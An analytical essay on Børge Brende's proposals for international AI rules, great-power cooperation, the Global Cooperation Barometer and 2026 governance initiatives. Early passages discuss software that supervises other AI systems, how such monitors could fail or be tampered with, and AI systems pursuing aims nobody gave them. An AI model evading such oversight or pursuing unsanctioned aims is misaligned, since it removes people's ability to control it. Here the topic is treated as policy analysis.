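Brende may have used "algorithm" as a metaphor for an international agreement on rules, since he said in the same session that he hoped the big powers would agree on "traffic rules". Such an agreement would have to state what companies and armies may not do with AI, and governments would need a way to detect violations and a penalty that even a powerful country would fear.

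Detection would probably be the hardest part. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, but a copied AI model takes up no more room than any other large file, and the same model may help both a doctor and a criminal. Large data centres are easier to find, but inspectors can't tell what the computers inside are doing just by seeing the building.

Governments would decide what counts as humankind's interest, and those with the strongest AI industries would have the most influence. Brende worried in Doha that Africa would be left behind. African countries could also end up following rules they had little part in writing. The inspectors would need the trust of both Washington and Beijing, and each might suspect them of passing its secrets to the other.

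Taken literally, Brende was describing a program that supervises other programs. AI developers already do this on a small scale, using some models to monitor others. A worldwide supervisor would need access to systems that companies and armies keep secret. Someone would also need the authority to act on its warnings, so even a technical solution would depend on a political agreement.

Its makers would then have to turn "the interest of humankind" into instructions. They could perhaps write a narrow rule, such as a ban on helping to attack hospitals' computers, but there is no agreed definition of humankind's interest as a whole. People disagree about how to weigh freedom against safety, or present needs against future ones, and whoever settled those questions for the supervisor would gain power over everyone else's AI.

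The supervisor could also fail. It might miss a harm its makers did not foresee, or an attacker might tamper with it. If its makers trained it much like the systems it watched, it might have the same weaknesses as those systems. A second supervisor, added to check the first, would have the same problem. Engineers could reduce the risk by keeping the supervisor simple, running several built by separate teams, and having people review a sample of its decisions, but somebody would still have to trust those people and their methods.

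An algorithmic supervisor is also in tension with Brende's wish to keep humans on top, because it would be in control if people could not understand its decisions or overrule them.

The two readings are compatible, because governments could agree on rules and use software to help enforce them. "An agreement on the algorithm" might mean just that. The agreement would have to come first, and governments have made little progress on it. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president were still gathering support for a call for better control of AI.

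### Misuse and loss of control

In his reported remarks, Brende never described AI escaping human control without anyone misusing it. His line about humans staying on top of the algorithms comes closest. In Dubai he also asked his audience to imagine AI systems that improve themselves, but the published account includes no statement from him about what might go wrong.

His proposed remedies of laws against misuse and limits on who can use a system work by changing what people do. They help much less if a careful, well-intentioned developer builds a system that pursues aims nobody gave it. A supervising program might help there if it could detect the problem, so the Doha idea may be more relevant to loss of control than to the crimes and weapons he usually talked about.

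Leaders of AI companies had raised this danger well before the Doha session. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious it was. Brende brought up nuclear weapons for a different reason, to say that AI, unlike them, could do good.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes Støre as saying that the authorities would have stepped in if three leaders of arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products.

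In Lausanne in October 2025, Brende spoke of an "AI arms race" and wondered whether the winner would take everything, but he advised the business school graduates in the audience to concentrate on "the business opportunities". He is not on record as asking for a slowdown in AI development.

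## How did he think rival powers and companies could cooperate on AI?

Brende hoped the United States and China would agree on a few rules for AI, but he did not ask them to stop racing each other. He expected them to agree out of self-interest rather than goodwill.

Brende argued that rival powers could cooperate on some problems out of self-interest, though he seems never to have set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts recur in his remarks from December 2024 to November 2025. In January 2025 he said that the three decades of growing cooperation after the Cold War had "definitely ended" and that "we are between world orders", according to RTÉ's *Era of increased cooperation 'definitely ended'*. In Berlin that autumn he described the contest between the United States and China as "basically a competition for hegemony or dominance in technology". The country that led in AI, quantum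 computing and similar fields would be "the most powerful nation coming out of this century", he told dpa, as Daily Sabah reported. But neither country could keep out what he called "problems that don't travel with a passport", such as pandemics and cybercrime, so each had a reason to work with the other on those. Earlier, in Doha, he had hoped there was "enough self-interest" for the big players "to agree on some traffic rules" for AI, according to The Sociable's transcript.

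He did not say what the rules would forbid. His one concrete example in Doha was cybercrime, which costs both countries money.

### From trade rules to "disordered cooperation"

Brende first argued for cooperation on trade. In 2019 he wanted the G20, the group of the largest economies, to update the trade system to respond to new technology. Later that year he wrote that working together was the only hope of facing down global risks, according to summaries on his World Economic Forum author page.

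Brende brought AI into his argument for cooperation in January 2020, years before his better-known remarks on its dangers. In *The world is becoming less stable*, which originally appeared in TIME, he wrote that AI raised questions about surveillance, weapons systems and faked videos that leaders needed to answer at once. He called for a "multilateral renewal" in which companies, academics and civil society would join governments.

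The same month, in *Building cooperation in an unsettled world*, Brende (2020) used the internet as his example of what rivalry could damage. He wrote that the number of users had grown from about 400 million to 2 billion between 2000 and 2010 thanks to a common platform largely outside national rivalries. Now the United States and China might build separate 5G networks, and company heads were warning of a technological "cold war". He hoped that mid-size powers and businesses would bring the two countries back towards cooperation.

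Brende appealed to self-interest that summer, during the pandemic. *The contours of future cooperation* described a "tech race" between the two countries and said AI could increase economic growth by as much as 30 per cent over 15 years in countries that mastered it. With so much at stake, he wrote, governments had come to see control of new technologies as a better route to power than cooperation. As a counterexample, he gave the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks cut interest rates together because, he argued, each country stood to gain. His tone was darker by January 2023, when he wrote of "a gradual slide from cooperation to competition to conflict" (Brende, 2023).

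He then put more hope in middle powers, countries that are not superpowers but can still influence others. In *Middle-power leadership is moving the global agenda forward. Here's how*, Brende (2024) named India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He cited McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add 2.6 to 4.4 trillion dollars a year to the world economy, and said this could happen only if countries and companies worked together. He offered as evidence Saudi Arabia's partnerships abroad and its promise to spend 2.5 per cent of GDP a year on research and innovation by 2040. This evidence is weak, because a national spending target is not cooperation. He was also praising his host, since he published the article in the week the Forum and Saudi Arabia were holding a joint meeting in Riyadh.

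In *How to Find Order in a Chaotic New World*, a New York Times article from early 2025, Brende called his approach "disordered cooperation". Countries would work with competitors on some problems and compete on others, with different partners each time. The United Nations would help set the agenda, and smaller networks of countries and companies would do more of the work. He thought the United States and China might cooperate on preventing pandemics and fighting cybercrime, and he pointed out that Washington and Moscow had worked together on smallpox and arms control during the Cold War. Judging by its summary, *Global cooperation has flatlined*, another article from that winter, had much the same message.

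By November 2025 he expected a "renaissance" for plurilateral deals, agreements among only some countries. He saw a "G4" of the United States, China, Europe and India forming, followed by fast-growing economies such as Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria and Brazil. He told dpa this would mean "suboptimal" solutions and more "friendshoring", the practice of moving supply chains to friendly countries. He was talking mostly about trade and investment, so applying his comments to AI rules is an inference. His aims were clearly more modest than in 2020, when he wanted to renew the whole system.

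### The Global Cooperation Barometer

Much of Brende's evidence came from the Global Cooperation Barometer, which the Forum produces with McKinsey. He signed the forewords of the 2025 and 2026 editions with McKinsey's head, Bob Sternfels.

The index combines 41 indicators across five equally weighted areas: trade and capital, innovation and technology, climate and nature, health, and peace and security. Some indicators track cooperative actions, such as trade or foreign aid, and others track outcomes, such as life expectancy. The researchers set each indicator to 1 in 2020, adjust it where possible for the size of the economy or population, and average the results. Most of the data are about two years old at publication.

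The 2024 edition of the World Economic Forum's Global Cooperation Barometer found cooperation declining after a decade of resilience because of violent conflict and a reversal in health, according to CNBC Africa's *Global cooperation declines after a decade of resilience* (2024). The Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2025* (2025) reported that cooperation had "flatlined" for three years, with peace and security lowering the average while technology kept rising. In the Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), the overall score hardly moved, but its make-up changed. Peacekeeping, multilateral resolutions and health aid had each fallen by more than a fifth since 2019, while cooperation in smaller groups of countries had continued. This supports Brende's forecast of plurilateral deals, or perhaps explains why he made it, since he gave the forecast two months before the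 edition came out.

Presenting the 2025 results at Davos, Sternfels called his own chart "very misleading" because a flat average can hide a lot, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Cooperation in a Divided World* (2025).

A deeper problem with the index is that none of the nine indicators in its technology score measures whether governments agree on rules for AI. The indicators include data flows, trade in IT goods and services, foreign students, patents and the price of lithium-ion batteries, and several go up when countries race each other. The technology score rose by about 3 per cent in 2024, mainly because of data flows and IT trade, and the researchers linked both to countries' efforts to get ahead in AI. Announced foreign investment in data centres then nearly doubled, from about 190 billion dollars in 2024 to 370 billion in 2025. Because data on cross-border research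 were scarce, the 2025 edition used total research spending instead, so a government's spending on a closed national AI laboratory could have raised the world's cooperation score.

The Forum's survey of its own experts produced a very different result. Of 171 current and former members of its advisory councils, 87 per cent said that cooperation on technology had got worse in 2025, the most pessimistic answer for any of the five areas. These are opinions from within the Forum's network, but the members were asked about cooperation itself.

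Independently of the index, the 2025 edition warned that rising government spending on AI, together with limits on foreign investment, could lead to an "AI arms race", in which countries treat every gain by a rival as a loss. That would make it harder to agree on safeguards. As a hopeful sign, the edition cited a meeting in Peru in November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

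### Countries without electricity or internet access

Brende also worried about countries that had no part in the AI race. Speaking in Doha about Africans without electricity or an internet connection, he asked, "How can you then be part of this revolution?" According to The Peninsula, he said that countries with the money and energy to develop AI would be better placed to lead.

The 20 per cent he gave for African internet use was about half the International Telecommunication Union's estimate for 2024. The union's estimate for rural Africa was a little under a quarter, so he may have used an outdated or rural figure. The error does not weaken his argument much, because most Africans were still offline, compared with about a third of people worldwide, and mobile internet access is no substitute for data centres.

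Brende's preference for plurilateral deals may not help countries short of electricity, though. Governments make such deals with partners that have something to offer, and these countries have little to bargain with in AI. The 2026 Barometer also reported that much of the newly announced foreign investment in chips, data centres and similar projects was going to advanced economies, above all the United States, and that development aid fell by almost 11 per cent in 2024. In his reported remarks in Doha, Brende named the problem but did not say who should pay for power lines and networks.

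### The AI Governance Alliance

Brende wanted companies as well as governments to take part in cooperation on AI. The main example from his presidency of the World Economic Forum is the AI Governance Alliance, which the Forum launched on 15 June 2023 (World Economic Forum, 2023). It had three areas of work: safe systems, sustainable uses of AI, and governance and regulation.

The Forum had made an earlier attempt, the Global AI Action Alliance, which started with more than 100 organisations and $500,000 from a foundation. Its steering committee included the head of IBM, the OECD, UNESCO and the trade union leader Sharan Burrow, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*.

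The newer body, which the World Economic Forum now calls the AI Global Alliance, has 603 members from more than 500 organisations. It has mostly held meetings and published documents, including a series of briefing papers in January 2024 and a report on regulating generative AI that October. Large AI companies welcomed it. Brad Smith of Microsoft said it would help people to govern AI responsibly "at the pace of technological change", and Kent Walker of Google looked forward to "21st-century frameworks for 21st-century technologies", according to ESG Mena's *World Economic Forum Launches AI Governance Alliance Focused on Responsible Generative AI*.

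Such praise is part of what critics object to. The Alliance gives unelected companies that sell AI a role in defining responsible AI, and the foundation that runs it gets most of its money from companies' fees. McQuillan (2024), in *World Economic Forum Davos 2024 meeting concludes*, reports the more general complaint that the Forum has a "democratic deficit" because not everyone at its events takes part on equal terms. The Alliance cannot pass laws, so the more realistic worry is that governments short of expertise will adopt definitions and priorities that companies have already shaped, or that companies will cite voluntary guidelines as a reason not to have binding rules.

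The Forum defends the arrangement by saying no one group can manage AI alone. In an article on the Alliance, the World Economic Forum (2024) argued that leaders from different countries and sectors had to work together so that everyone would benefit. A Forum report from September 2026, after Brende had left, argues more bluntly that a handful of companies control the most advanced models and the computing power behind them, and that "states are not the custodians of these advanced technologies", according to Times of Oman's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need 'institutionalised' public-private cooperation* (2026). The report also acknowledges that national security and companies' commercial interests may conflict.

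This is a good reason to consult AI companies, but not to let them decide. Financial regulators regularly consult banks and still write the rules themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Alliance limited companies to an advisory role. Its membership figures don't settle the question, because 500 organisations can sign a document that five of them wrote.

### Would self-interest be enough?

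The comparison with traffic rules makes cooperation between governments look easier than it is. Once everyone else drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left mainly endangers himself, so most people obey without much policing. Some AI agreements, such as common technical standards or an emergency phone line, would work the same way. But each side might gain by breaking a limit on cyberattacks, or on how powerful a model each country may train, even if both would prefer to have the limit.

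A made-up example shows why. Suppose each country gets 3 points a year if both keep the rule and 1 point if both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gets 4 and the other gets 0. In any single year, a country gets more by breaking the rule, whether the other keeps it (4 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). So both break it and get 1, though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

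The agreement can survive if countries face the same choice every year. If cheating ends it for good, the cheat gains one point this year and loses two in every later year. A country then does better by keeping the rule, as long as it values next year's points at least a third as much as this year's. But this assumes that the other side notices within a year. If noticing takes five years, the country must value each year's points at least 80 per cent as much as those of the year before. Self-interest can therefore sustain the agreement only if verification is quick enough.

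Brende's claim that the leader in AI will be the most powerful nation of the century further weakens his hope that self-interest will produce rules. If the claim is right, cheating successfully is worth far more than 4 points. At 20 points, the threshold is nearly 90 per cent even when the other side notices within a year, and a country that expected a decisive lead might not fear the penalty at all.

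His historical examples mostly don't involve this difficulty. No government gained an advantage by keeping smallpox, and a central bank that cut interest rates in 2008 was helping its own economy. Arms control is the closer parallel, and the two superpowers used satellites, and later inspectors, to check on each other. The promise by Biden and Xi is also an easy case, because neither country has much reason to want software deciding when to launch its missiles. Brende did not mention verification in his reported remarks on traffic rules. Verification is harder for AI than for missiles because models are easy to copy and hide.

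Brende may have overstated the rivalry. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) analysed 327 official policy documents and concluded that the usual picture of a zero-sum race between Washington and Beijing misrepresents international AI policy. If that is right, governments would gain less from cheating than Brende's prediction implies, and cooperation would be easier. But policy documents contain only what governments are willing to say in public, so they are unlikely to reveal plans to break rules.

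### What governments did in 2026

The heads of AI companies at Davos in January 2026 mostly spoke as if the race were real. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said China was only months behind the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). A gap that small makes it more tempting to cheat on an agreement, because even a short breach might change who leads.

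In June both men, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and others, met the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, at Evian in France, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026). The meeting was the kind of public-private cooperation Brende had promoted, but elected leaders hosted it. It produced no joint declaration. Access to American AI was one source of tension, after US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models temporarily. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. This would be the kind of plurilateral deal Brende had predicted, though the dispute over access suggests that friendshoring is less dependable than it sounds.

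The United States and China agreed on AI principles in September 2026, but these were close to the opposite of traffic rules. All G20 members backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones, and demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the US technology adviser, told the delegates that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". He said China had signed these "Carolina Principles", though he did not give reporters a copy, according to a report carried by Euronext. Countries can still write rules for what Kratsios called "novel" situations, and the agreement shows that the two rivals can sign the same text on AI. It is also easy to keep because it mostly involves governments holding back, which suits the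 Trump administration's preference for light regulation.

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published the initiative closest to what Brende, a Norwegian, had asked for, a call for control of the most advanced AI models. They want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international AI institution that could set standards, enable verification and summon states that cross agreed lines. This goes well beyond anything Brende proposed in public, and it addresses the weakness in his argument from self-interest.

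Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed by that day, according to the list that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen published. Kenya and South Africa were among them, so support extended beyond rich countries. The United Arab Emirates was the only one of the three middle powers Brende had praised in 2024 to sign, and Europe was the only member of his "G4" to do so. Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey had backed the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier, and it is not obvious how they will reconcile those principles with the call.

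A coalition without the United States and China can still do useful work. It can test models before they go on sale in its own markets, and it includes the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But a dangerous AI system built outside the coalition could harm everyone in it, unlike a trade deal, which benefits its members even if outsiders ignore it. When a radio host asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such a call would change, he admitted it was a fair question and said there was little choice but to try every diplomatic tool available.
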